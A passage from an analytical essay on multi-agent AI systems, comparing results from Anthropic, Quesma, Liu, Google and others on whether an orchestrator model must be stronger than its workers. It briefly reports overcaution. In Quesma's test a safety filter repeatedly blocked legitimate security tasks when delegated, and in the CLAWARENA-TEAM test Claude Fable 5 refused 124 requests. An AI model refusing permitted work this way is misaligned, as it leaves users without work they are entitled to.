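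The workers are also generalists. Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, a guide to choosing among its models, says that the model classes do not specialise in one type of work and differ mainly in how hard a problem they can handle. A system made of such models can't show whether narrow workers need a generalist to coordinate them.

### Cheaper workers in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was recommending this design as a way to save money. *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026) gives a worked example in which Claude Fable 5, from the model class above Opus, directs Sonnet 5 workers. The task was to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for each of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, using only official pages. Fable 5 had no search tools. It could not see its workers' instructions and knew only what its own prompt said about the workers.

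As a control, Abrams ran Fable 5 alone with the search tools and told it to verify every fact as thoroughly as the team did. Both read about the same amount. The team cost roughly 40% as much and finished in about a third of the time, because the cheap workers processed 84% to 98% of its input tokens. Without the strict instructions, Fable 5 alone cost less than the team, but it read and checked less.

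Both took the list of parks from the model's memory and wrongly put Kings Canyon in tenth place, which belongs to Great Smoky Mountains. They then verified the fee for a park that should not have been on the list. The plan depended on facts about the parks, which general skill at delegating doesn't supply. But the orchestrator didn't need to know those facts itself because, as Abrams points out, it could have had a worker check the list. An orchestrator that recognises what it doesn't know needs much less knowledge of each domain.

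Anthropic's developers also published a BrowseComp result in which a Fable 5 orchestrator with Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a post from a company that sells an orchestration kit, gives the figures as 86.8% accuracy at $18.53 per problem, against 90.8% at $40.56. Neither makes clear whether the baseline was one Fable 5 agent or a team of them. If it was a team, using much weaker workers lowered accuracy by only four points, so the workers' strength matters little on this test when a strong model is in charge. If it was a single agent, the comparison changed both the workers and the number of agents. Fable 5 was in charge either way, so the result doesn't show how a weaker orchestrator would do.

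The savings also depend on how much reading a problem requires. Claude Fast reports tests by Lance Martin, an Anthropic employee, on an easier subset of BrowseComp that needed about 0.37 million tokens of reading per problem instead of 31 million. The team cost 60% more than Fable 5 alone on this subset and did no better.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the orchestrator writes a brief of 2,000 tokens and gets back a report of the same length. In July 2026 Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and Sonnet 5 cost $2 and $10. One model pays to write each message and the other pays to read it, which comes to $0.144. Moving n tokens of reading from Fable 5 to Sonnet 5 saves $8 per million, so delegation breaks even when

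n × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.144, or n = 18,000 tokens.

Prices have since changed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at $8 and $40, and Sonnet 5's introductory price was due to rise to $3 and $15 after August. The same exchange would now break even at about 26,000 tokens. That is still very few for a long research task, so a company can afford an expensive generalist as orchestrator even if a weaker model would do.

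### A cheap model that asks for advice

The reverse arrangement puts the cheaper model in charge. *The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, April 2026) introduced a tool that lets a cheaper model, the executor, run a task from start to finish and consult a stronger one, the adviser, on decisions it can't handle. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, the executor chooses when to call the adviser but does not write a question. The system sends the adviser the full transcript of the task, including every tool result. The adviser, which has no tools, replies with a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long, and the executor continues the task.

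Anthropic's guide reports that Sonnet 5, with Fable 5 as an adviser, came within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, at 63% of the price. The Decoder puts the score at about 92% of Fable 5's and says Sonnet 5 consulted Fable 5 about once per task. Neither gives Sonnet 5's score without an adviser, so it's hard to tell how much the advice contributed.

This arrangement splits coordination between two models. Sonnet 5 decides when to call Fable 5 and puts everything together, while Fable 5 helps with planning and checking. The model in charge is weaker than the system as a whole. This is only slight evidence against the claim that an orchestrator must be as strong as its network, because a model as strong as the network still reads everything. Anthropic requires the adviser, here Fable 5, to be at least as capable as the executor.

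The executor also has to recognise when it needs help. In Anthropic's tests, a short reminder to consult the adviser raised the pass rate of Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, by about 7 percentage points. The reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's pass rate. On tasks where the executor would normally have waited until its seventh turn or later to consult the adviser, a reminder on the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Tomašev and colleagues' proposal for direct delegation assumes that agents can recognise their own limits to some extent. Haiku seems to do this less well than the larger models, and a reminder written by people partly made up for that.

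Advice seems to help most once the work is under way. Claude Fast also relays an experiment that Martin called Parameter Golf, in which Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 together achieved about 90% of the improvement that Fable 5 achieved alone, at about 34% of the token cost. Fable 5's initial ranking of the options was negatively correlated with what worked. Most of the benefit came from later checkpoints, where Fable 5 got Sonnet 5 to reconsider its priorities, because Sonnet 5 tended to keep chasing small gains. This is one person's experiment, reported second-hand. If the result holds up, a strong model's initial plan matters less than its ability to revise the plan as results come in, and a plan written in advance can't replace that ability.

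### Four ways a strong orchestrator went wrong

A 2026 test by the company Quesma was less favourable to strong orchestrators. It put Fable 5 in charge of three other Claude models: Haiku 4.5 gathered information, Opus 5 did the work and Sonnet 5 reviewed it. Quesma told Fable 5 to plan and delegate without changing any files itself. The four models attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 five times and solved 78%, which put them seventh on a leaderboard where every other entry was a single model. The run cost $1,178, about twice as much as the winning entry, which scored 83.8%.

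The first failure came from delegation. A safety filter blocked three legitimate security tasks every time Fable 5 passed them to Opus 5. When Quesma gave Opus 5 the same tasks directly, it solved them in all six attempts. Quesma suspects the requests looked more suspicious without their original context, but could not confirm this. If that's right, a single agent would have had an advantage over the team because it sees the whole request.

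Fable 5 also skipped checks. Quesma let it decide when to call the reviewer, and it made the call in 76% of attempts. Those attempts succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 43% for the others. But Fable 5 tended to call the reviewer when it thought the work was finished, as Quesma acknowledges, so many of the unreviewed attempts had probably gone wrong already. Quesma's conclusion that compulsory review would have put first place within reach therefore doesn't follow.

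The third problem was cost. Quesma had given the job with the most volume to Opus 5, an expensive model, which generated most of the tokens and accounted for 58% of the bill. This was Quesma's mistake, because it had fixed each model's role in advance. The orchestrator, Fable 5, could choose which role to call, but it could not give routine work to a cheaper executor.

Finally, Fable 5 sometimes kept delegating without making progress. Attempts with three to five hand-offs succeeded 90% of the time, at $2.41 each. With six or more, the success rate fell to 50% and the cost rose to $9.51. The extra hand-offs may be a result of trouble rather than its cause, because the orchestrator has more reason to delegate again when an attempt is going badly. Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, since the success rate fell only from 85% on easy tasks to 76% on hard ones.

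Quesma blames the set-up and says none of the problems came from the models being too dumb. That seems fair for the refusals and the bill. But an orchestrator's job includes deciding when to check and when to stop delegating, and one of the strongest generalists available did not do this reliably with a minimal prompt. Quesma kept the prompt minimal to measure delegation, not prompt-writing. Anthropic's engineers had written rules for these decisions after watching their early agents get them wrong. Being a generalist is apparently not enough to make a model a good orchestrator, though Quesma ran only the team on the full benchmark, so its test doesn't show whether Fable 5 would have done better alone.

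## Two experiments that vary the orchestrator and the workers separately

Anthropic and Quesma both used a strong model as the orchestrator, so their results can't show how the same workers would have done under a weaker one. One could find out by testing a weak model and a strong model in all four combinations of orchestrator and workers.

| | Weak workers | Strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak orchestrator | Does organising weak models improve on one of them working alone? | Can strong workers make up for a weak orchestrator? |
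| Strong orchestrator | Can a strong orchestrator make up for weak workers? | What is the best this design can do? |

The mixed teams show where strong models are needed. If a strong orchestrator with weak workers scores close to the best possible, while a weak orchestrator with strong workers scores poorly, then the orchestrator has to be strong, as the objection predicts. If both mixed teams do well, a strong model in either role is enough. If both do badly, both roles need strong models.

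Each model also has to attempt the tasks alone with the workers' tools, because a weak orchestrator may just be passing every task on to a strong worker.

### An orchestrator that cannot open the code

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) reports results for weak workers. The tasks were 200 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported in Python projects. A model resolves an issue if its change to the code passes the project's tests. The strong model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the weak one was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

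The orchestrator, which Liu calls the manager, works only with text and never sees the project's files. It reads the issue and writes two or three questions for workers to investigate, such as how a certain function handles a missing value. The workers search the code in parallel and send back written reports. The orchestrator can then ask more questions or write a plan, which gives the cause of the bug, the files to change and, ideally, the exact replacement code. After three rounds of questions, it must write a plan. A worker makes the change, and the orchestrator reads it and approves it or sends corrections, for up to three rounds.

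Liu arrived at this design by trial and error. Early orchestrators could open files, and tended to read one and then wrongly announce that the bug was already fixed. They resolved at most one of five practice issues. Orchestrators without file access resolved two, and three once they could ask follow-up questions. One early orchestrator wrote 317 questions about a single issue and crashed the system, so the limit is now three per round. Five issues are too few to measure anything, but the design process shows how much of the coordination came from a person. Ordinary program code sets the order of the phases and the limits on each. Sonnet only had to decide what to ask, what the answers meant and what to change.

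The results on the 200 issues were:

| Arrangement | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 directs GPT-5-mini | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.6 only reviews GPT-5-mini's work | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 51% |

With Sonnet directing it, GPT-5-mini resolved 11 percentage points more issues than it did alone. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of that difference is

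√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 points, so the gain is probably real. The team's lead over Sonnet alone is only four issues and could easily be chance.

So there is little sign that the network added any capability to its orchestrator. On a subset of 50 issues, the team resolved 28 of the 29 that Sonnet resolved alone, plus four more. The main benefit was lower cost. Liu estimates that the team used about 6,600 Sonnet tokens per issue, compared with 30,000 for Sonnet alone, but that with the cheap worker's tokens included, it used more than twice as many in total as Sonnet alone. Liu based these estimates on typical prompt and session lengths, not measured token counts.

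Sonnet's plans seem to have mattered more than its checks. When GPT-5-mini worked freely and Sonnet only reviewed the result, the pair did just 2 points better than GPT-5-mini alone. But the comparison doesn't isolate planning. Liu improved the review-only version twice during the test, and that version also lacked a rule that turned out to be important: in the full version, the worker may use its own judgement on the first attempt but must follow the orchestrator's corrections exactly on later ones.

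On the 50-issue subset, GPT-5-mini alone resolved 22 issues. A team managed by Sonnet resolved 26 when the worker always had to follow orders exactly, 27 when it was always free to use its judgement, and 32 with a rule that combined the two. About half of the improvement therefore depended on that rule, which Liu had worked out and built into the system, so Sonnet did not have to discover for itself when to let the worker use its judgement.

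Liu also tested GPT-5-mini as both orchestrator and worker on the same 50 issues. This team resolved 21 issues (42%), against 22 (44%) for GPT-5-mini alone, and used roughly five times as many tokens. The organisation didn't appear to help, but a difference of one issue is too small to support Liu's conclusion that organisation does harm when the orchestrator is no more capable than the worker. Liu warns that identical runs can differ by 10 points on small subsets.

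Comparing the two orchestrators is more informative. With the same workers, procedure and 50 issues, the team resolved 32 with Sonnet as orchestrator and 21 with GPT-5-mini. This is the substitution test for whether an orchestrator has to be as strong as its network, and the score fell to about what GPT-5-mini could resolve alone. GPT-5-mini's plans looked plausible but named files that did not exist or proposed changes that did not address the cause of the bug, and the worker carried them out as written.

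Every component of the weaker team was GPT-5-mini, so it had no strong worker whose ability a weak orchestrator could have wasted. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the objection than it looks, because it fits equally well with the view that the orchestrator must be strong and the view that some component must be. Liu did not test GPT-5-mini directing Sonnet, which would have distinguished between the two views.

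It isn't obvious how Sonnet would have done as a worker under a weaker orchestrator. On its first attempt a worker sees the whole issue as well as the plan, so Sonnet might have ignored a bad plan and fixed the bug. Even GPT-5-mini could sometimes improve on its instructions. In one run it fixed a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, by adding a parameter that Sonnet's plan had left out. Sonnet could not have known to include it, because none of the workers' reports mentioned it. So a worker can understand something its orchestrator doesn't, though we can't tell from one example how often this happens. In Google's mixed-capability teams and NVIDIA's Orchestrator-8B, weaker models do direct stronger ones.

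### Strong workers under a weak orchestrator

In *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026) included the combination missing from Liu's experiment. They used Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, with orchestrators of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters (8B or 32B) and workers ranging from 1.7B to 32B. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and models with more of them are usually more capable.

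Their main test used 165 questions from GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that often require searching the web, reading an attached file or calculating something. One worker searches the web, another writes and runs code, and another reads files. The orchestrator analyses the question, chooses a worker, writes it a short brief and records the findings from each step, then decides on the next step or gives an answer. The orchestrator therefore does all the planning, routing and integration, and any checking.

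The researchers could also turn reasoning on or off for each component. With reasoning on, a model writes out its thoughts before it acts. If we count an 8B orchestrator as strong when it reasons and weak when it doesn't, their results fill the whole table. These are the percentages of GAIA questions that the team answered correctly:

| 8B orchestrator | 1.7B workers | 8B workers | 32B workers |
|---|---|---|---|
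| Without reasoning | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| With reasoning | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |

When the orchestrator reasoned, making the workers nearly nineteen times larger raised the number of correct answers from 38 to 39. When it didn't reason, larger workers added nine correct answers, so they compensated a little for poor orchestration. But the largest workers under the non-reasoning orchestrator still scored about 10 points less than the smallest workers under the reasoning one. Żywot and colleagues describe such systems as "planner-limited", meaning that the orchestrator sets the limit on performance and the workers matter much less.

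A bigger orchestrator didn't help, though it should have if a lack of capability in the orchestrator were the limit. With 8B workers and reasoning turned on for every component, the team scored 24.8% under the 8B orchestrator and 21.2% under the 32B one. The difference is six questions and may be chance, but it shows no sign of improvement. Turning on reasoning had raised the score by between 10 and 15 points.

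This matters for the objection because reasoning adds no knowledge. The 8B orchestrator has the same parameters in both rows of the table, so it has the same knowledge of history or chemistry with or without reasoning. Reasoning improved how it used that knowledge while it was working. "Planner-limited" correctly describes where the bottleneck was, but it doesn't follow that the planner needed more knowledge of each domain.

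The individual failures support this. One task was to find how a character called Teal'c replies to a question in an online video. Without reasoning, the orchestrator repeatedly requested a video analysis tool that did not exist, until it had used all fifteen of its turns. With reasoning, it noticed that it had no such tool, ran one web search and found the line. Another task was to find the shop in a mall with the lowest ratio of revenue to rent, using a spreadsheet that listed both. A worker read the file correctly in both runs, but only the reasoning orchestrator had worked out in advance that it needed to divide revenue by rent and look for the smallest result. Both tasks required some common sense about how to approach them, but little knowledge of television or retail.

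Reasoning could also make things worse. In one case, the orchestrator reasoned that it could not get an online document and gave up without searching for it.

The workers' size may have mattered so little because their jobs were small. Each received one brief and gave one reply, so a 32B worker had few opportunities to use its extra ability. The team did need the workers, since its score fell from 23.0% to 13.3% without the web searcher and to 16.4% without the file reader. But if a system leaves all the difficult decisions to the orchestrator, the orchestrator will be the bottleneck. A worker's strength would presumably matter much more if it had to prove a theorem or diagnose a patient.

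A reasoning orchestrator may score better because it solves more of the problems itself, rather than because it orchestrates better. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the orchestrator stopped calling workers altogether once it could reason. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the number of calls fell from 72 to 5. Some of the improvement on GAIA may have the same cause, although many GAIA questions can't be answered without a search.

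The advantage of reasoning over size is also less secure than the table suggests. In another version of the paper, Żywot and colleagues used different software to coordinate the agents and gave every role in a team the same model. Reasoning by the orchestrator raised the 8B team's score only from 10.3% to 12.7%, and it lowered the 32B team's from 25.5% to 20.6%. Size clearly helped in that system, since the 32B team scored more than twice as high as the 8B team without reasoning. But we can't tell whether the larger orchestrator or the larger workers were responsible, because both changed together. How much an orchestrator gains from reasoning seems to depend heavily on the rest of the system.

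### Other pairings of orchestrators and workers

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance in ordinary office, banking and travel tasks. A weak planner hurt performance more than a weak executor did, and stronger executors did not make up for a weak planner.

*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) tried every pairing of five orchestrator models with five worker models in a system that manages simulations of energy use in buildings. A user might ask how a more efficient cooling system and a larger battery would affect a building's costs and comfort, and the orchestrator divides the work among 11 specialist workers with 72 tools. When the orchestrator was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in the experiment, accuracy stayed high even if the workers had only 1.7 billion parameters. Better workers helped little when the orchestrator was weak.

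Much of this apparently strong support for the claim that systems are planner-limited comes from how Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy. They checked whether the system called the expected workers and tools, in the expected order, with the right settings. The orchestrator makes most of those decisions, so a worker that was better at its own job would have had little effect on the score.

Their results are more useful as evidence of how weak an orchestrator can be. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model when OpenAI released it in 2024, and it was far behind the frontier by 2026. It still scored between 91% and 95% at every level of complexity. But it had a great deal of help, because the system's designers had written a description of each worker and tool, and the whole system dealt with one subject. Bigger models weren't reliably better orchestrators in this setting. A model with 4 billion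 parameters did worse overall than one with 1.7 billion. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the larger model tried to plan for itself but wasn't good enough at it, while the smaller one just followed instructions.

### Why passing on correct reports is not enough

In all these experiments the orchestrator could in principle have done the workers' jobs, given their tools. *CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes delegation unavoidable. Its test has 258 tasks across 41 scenarios from law, medicine, engineering, business and science. The orchestrator can read text but can't see images, hear recordings or open some of the folders. It has to create workers that can, write their instructions, and decide which tools and files each of them gets. The workers use the same models in every run, and only the orchestrator changes.

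Scripts check the finished work, such as a number in a report, and give no credit for good delegation. An orchestrator can therefore faithfully pass on accurate reports from every worker and still fail. For example, one worker might listen to a recording of an interview and hear a figure of 45, while another reads a transcript that says 54. Both report their source accurately. The orchestrator has to notice the conflict and realise that the recording is better evidence of what the person said. If it just includes both figures, or picks the more convenient one, the report is wrong.

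Xiong and colleagues planted traps of this kind throughout the scenarios. Some folders contain an outdated copy of a file under the same name. New files arrive between tasks and may retract part of an earlier file. In a smart-home scenario, one orchestrator took a humidity reading from a misleading transcript when it should have had a worker check the original source. In a product-launch scenario, the orchestrator acknowledged a correction in conversation but never made it in the document.

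These are small versions of Fodor's problem about integration. Nothing in the report on the transcript marks it as unreliable, and its significance depends on another report and perhaps on a file that arrived three tasks ago. An orchestrator can handle this without the worker's ability to understand speech, but it needs to understand what recordings and transcripts are and how errors get into them. That knowledge is hard to write down in advance for every pair of sources.

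Claude Fable 5 completed the most tasks, 74.4%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 69.8%, and GLM-4.7-Flash, the weakest of the twelve orchestrators, completed 34.5%. The most useful comparison is with Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model that also powered the text and image workers. With Gemma orchestrating mostly copies of itself, the team completed 56.6%. Replacing only the orchestrator with Fable 5 raised the result by almost 18 percentage points.

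A stronger orchestrator helped, but the team under Gemma still completed three-quarters as many tasks as the team under Fable 5, so a frontier model was not essential. The test cannot show how these scores compare with what each orchestrator could do alone, because it was designed so that none of them could finish alone. A fair comparison would give Fable 5 direct access to the images and folders, which it was capable of using.

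Xiong and colleagues say that because every orchestrator had the same workers, differences between the scores reflect management skill rather than raw capability. I expect the two are harder to separate, because the orchestrators could read many of the files, edit documents and run commands themselves. A more capable one could therefore score higher by doing its own share of the work better. Each model also had only one run, so the small gaps between most of them are hard to interpret. Fable 5's result includes 124 times when it refused a request and another Claude model, Opus 4.8, took over.

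The headline score combines task completion with how carefully the orchestrator managed its workers:

score = C × (T + R + F + M) / 4.

C is the share of tasks completed. T is the share of the tools given to a worker that it actually used, and F is the same for files. R is lower if a worker that should only read files also received tools for changing them. M is lower if image and audio specialists did not in fact look at images or listen to audio. Fable 5's score was

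0.744 × (0.764 + 0.988 + 0.492 + 0.979) / 4 ≈ 0.60.

Because the formula multiplies C by the rest, tidy management can't make up for failing the task.

The score's components suggest that some coordination functions are much easier than others. Eleven of the twelve orchestrators, including Gemma, scored above 92% on M. Once they had created a specialist for images, they nearly always used it for images. This kind of routing takes little understanding, because the file type determines which specialist to use. By contrast, no orchestrator reached 50% on F, so workers typically received at least twice as many files as they opened. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a failure of management, and it is a security risk, since a worker that goes wrong can do more damage with more access. But to hand over exactly the right files, an orchestrator would have to know in advance which ones contained the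 answer, so it is sometimes reasonable to give a worker extra files and let it find the relevant ones.

Different models may also be good at different parts of the job. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators on eight tasks. GPT-5.4 was the best on six of them, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, was noticeably worse at delegating and at combining results. Between these extremes, Kimi K2.5 was the steadiest on tasks that depended on delegation, while a large Qwen3.5 model did better on tasks that depended on integration. A designer could therefore give routing to one model and integration to another, and then no single component would be the orchestrator. Both models would still be generalists, like every orchestrator in these experiments.

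## Google's comparison of teams with and without an orchestrator

Every team described so far had an orchestrator. Removing the orchestrator and leaving the other agents to coordinate among themselves is another way to learn what it contributes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers, most of them at Google, extended the study in 2026 to 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design.

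### One model, five designs

They ran each model alone and in four kinds of team made up of copies of that model:

- In a centralised team, an orchestrator splits the task among three workers, follows their progress and combines what they find, for up to five rounds. The workers do not talk to each other.
- A decentralised team is a leaderless team of three agents. They debate for three rounds, reading each other's messages, and then vote.
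- Three independent agents work without communicating at all. A final step joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its workers can also exchange a limited number of messages.

In a decentralised team, every agent starts with the whole task and does some of the planning, checking and integration. Comparing it with a centralised team therefore shows the effect of putting one agent in charge. The independent design is a less useful comparison because it removes the orchestrator, the communication and nearly all of the integration at once.

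Kim and colleagues say they matched the designs for computation, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their other figures don't fit this. On the first four benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and centralised teams 46.3%. With equal token use they would have had almost the same number of successes per 1,000 tokens, but the reported values are 67.7 and 21.5. The implied ratio of tokens used is

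(46.3 / 21.5) / (46.6 / 67.7) ≈ 3.1,

so centralised teams apparently used about three times as many tokens as single agents. For decentralised teams the ratio is 2.9. The comparison between the two kinds of team is thus reasonably fair, but a team's lead over a single agent may partly reflect extra work, as in Anthropic's evaluation.

### No overall advantage for the orchestrator

The six benchmarks cover financial analysis, office chores such as email and scheduling (Workbench), crafting items in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft), web research (BrowseComp-Plus), software issues (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench). These are the average success rates in per cent:

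| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 55 |
| Workbench | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 56 |
| PlanCraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 17.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 21 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 35.0 |

The last two rows average the results that Kim and colleagues list for each model. The rounded scores for independent agents are calculated from the percentage changes the paper reports.

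Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on four of the six benchmarks, and averaged 46% against 44%. That lead is too small to show that orchestrators lower scores. On the last two benchmarks each model attempted only 20 tasks, so the score for one model in one design is typically uncertain by about 20 points either way. But the results give no evidence that a team of general models needs one of them as an orchestrator.

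Teams improved most over a single agent on the Finance Agent benchmark. A single agent searches for news, then for company filings, and runs out of turns before it has searched widely enough. A team can study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. Independent agents, with no orchestrator or communication, still achieved roughly 70% of the centralised team's improvement, so most of the gain seems to come from running more searches in parallel.

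On PlanCraft, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six pieces of diorite on the grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one worker research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. The orchestrator planned poorly, since one worker could have done the whole job. But that can't fully explain the teams' results, because decentralised teams lost 24 points and independent agents lost 40 without an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the task's structure, because each step depends on the one before and coordination uses up effort that the agents need for reasoning.

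The study's most reliable statistical result is that extra agents help less when a single agent is already good at the task, and tend to do harm once it succeeds more than about 45% of the time. GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest model in the study, fixed one of the 20 software issues alone and seven in a team, both with and without an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 14 alone, but only 10 in a team with an orchestrator and 11 in a team without one. GPT-5-mini, which gained nothing from organisation in Liu's experiment, fixed eight alone, 10 in a team with an orchestrator and six in a team without one.

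The GPT-5-nano result is some evidence that a network can do more than its orchestrator could alone, although the team probably used more tokens. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so a current frontier model would pass the 45% mark on many more of these tasks and would presumably gain less from a team of its own copies.

### Does an orchestrator catch more errors?

Even if leaderless teams score as well overall, an orchestrator might be better at catching mistakes. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary on Google's research blog, Kim and Liu (2026) call the orchestrator a "validation bottleneck" because it can catch mistakes before they spread. They report that centralised teams amplified errors by a factor of 4.4 and independent agents by 17.2. The full paper gives a factor of 7.8 for decentralised teams.

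These factors do not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent. A single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks in the first four benchmarks, so no team could fail even twice as often. If P is the share of tasks completed, the ratio of failure rates for independent agents is

(1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single) = (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18.

The same calculation gives 1.01 for centralised teams and 0.98 for decentralised teams. According to the 2026 revision, the larger factors measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, and Kim and colleagues estimate them from the tokens in the agents' logs. Kim and Liu describe the factors as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which is a different quantity.

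Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts success from the model's capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. The error factor had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66). One reason is that they gave each design a single value for every model and benchmark, 4.4 for centralised teams and 7.8 for decentralised ones. The regression therefore can't separate the factor's effect from those of other differences between the designs, such as how many messages the agents send or how often they repeat each other's work. The factors also don't follow the success rates closely, since decentralised teams have a much higher factor than centralised teams but succeed slightly more often.

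An earlier analysis of four benchmarks found that error amplification did more damage on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007). The effect was no longer significant when the researchers added the other two benchmarks (p = 0.33). In the new analysis, designs with high error amplification factors do relatively worse on tasks that a single agent handles well (p = 0.02), but this result is not significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. Any other weakness of the independent design, such as the lack of a vote, could also produce it.

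The breakdown of errors by type is more informative. The rate at which agents failed to use information they had already established was 8.3% in centralised teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 24.1% when agents worked independently. For logical contradictions, the rates were 9.1%, 11.5% and 16.8%. Centralised and decentralised teams made numerical errors equally often. The orchestrator therefore caught slightly more mistakes, but agents that read each other's work caught most of the same ones.

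### Mixing weak and strong models

A smaller set of runs on BrowseComp-Plus used different models for the orchestrator and the workers, including the combination that Liu did not test. Kim and colleagues report that a weak orchestrator with strong workers outperformed an all-strong team by 31%. This result comes from one pair of Claude models on 100 tasks. The team solved 42% with Sonnet 3.7 directing Sonnet 4.5, and an all-Sonnet 4.5 team solved 32%. The 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7, so it could be chance. The paper's appendix also lists the 42% as one point below the all-strong team, which would put that team at 43% and leave no gain.

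The appendix gives the following percentages for the three model families. The all-strong scores follow from the differences listed there.

| Weaker and stronger model | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 | 21 | 19 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 23 | 18 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 | 42 | 37 | 43 |

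In every family, the team with strong workers did a little better than the team with a strong orchestrator. Across the three families, the teams with strong workers solved 86 of 300 tasks and the teams with strong orchestrators solved 74, a difference that could again be chance. Still, the results don't support the idea that strength matters more in the orchestrator than in the workers. Żywot and colleagues found that it did, but their workers had much smaller jobs. Here the workers could take three steps in each of up to five rounds, and the answer depended on how well they searched.

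These results also do not contradict Liu's experiment, where the workers were weak under both orchestrators, but in the Claude runs strong workers seem to have made up for a weaker orchestrator. In the OpenAI and Google runs they did not, and both mixed teams did much worse than the all-strong team, which suggests that both roles may need a strong model.

But a seventh mixed team, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 workers, makes that conclusion doubtful. It solved only 17%, the lowest score of all, although none of its members was weak, so something other than capability must have contributed. Perhaps models work less well with instructions written by a different model. If so, the mixed teams in the table may have lost points for the same reason.

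Mixed teams did better without an orchestrator. A team of one GPT-5 agent and two GPT-5-nano agents solved 51% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a team of three GPT-5 agents. The two weaker agents could have outvoted the stronger one, so they must often have accepted its findings or found the answer themselves. Six such mixed teams scored on average 2 points higher than teams made up only of strong agents, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger member. A team without an orchestrator may therefore depend on a strong generalist that has no authority over the others.

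### Leaderless teams of generalists

The teams without an orchestrator still had general capability. Each agent in a decentralised team of GPT-5 copies can plan the task, judge the others' arguments and write the answer, so the team has three components with broad understanding instead of one. The study is good evidence that no single agent has to be in charge, but it can't show whether a team could manage without a generalist.

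The comparison is also a weak test of routing, because all the agents in the main runs had the same knowledge and tools, so the orchestrator had no specialist to choose. Agents in the mixed teams differed in strength but not in specialism. A better test would use models trained for different domains, which Kim and colleagues leave for future work.

Teams of models from different companies come somewhat closer, because each model gets different questions right. Such a team has no orchestrator to decide whose answer to trust, so its members have to work that out themselves.

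### Choosing an answer by vote

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, tested this with four frontier models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model could propose an answer or vote for an existing one. If a model proposed a new answer during the vote, voting restarted. Once every model had proposed an answer and voted, the model whose answer won read the latest proposals, the votes and the reasons for them, and wrote the final response. A general model still combined the answers, but the group chose which model did so for each question.

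On graduate-level science questions, the group answered 87.4% correctly and the best single model, Gemini, 85.9%. On a test of following instructions, the group scored 88.0% and the best single model, GPT-5, 87.4%. On reasoning about stories, such as murder mysteries, the group scored 68.3% and Gemini, again the best single model, 69.6%. None of these differences is statistically significant. The group's main advantage was that it did about as well as the best model on every test without being told which model that was.

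The group could have done much better, since at least one model had the right answer to 95.5% of the science questions. In most of the group's failures, then, a model had the right answer but the others did not adopt it. For example, only Claude correctly worked out how many stars from a list a telescope instrument could detect, and the group voted for a more detailed but wrong analysis. Disagreement helped on a question about the distance of a quasar. Claude first calculated 6 billion parsecs, but after seeing that the others had different answers, it checked its work and changed its answer to 8 billion, which was correct and won the vote.

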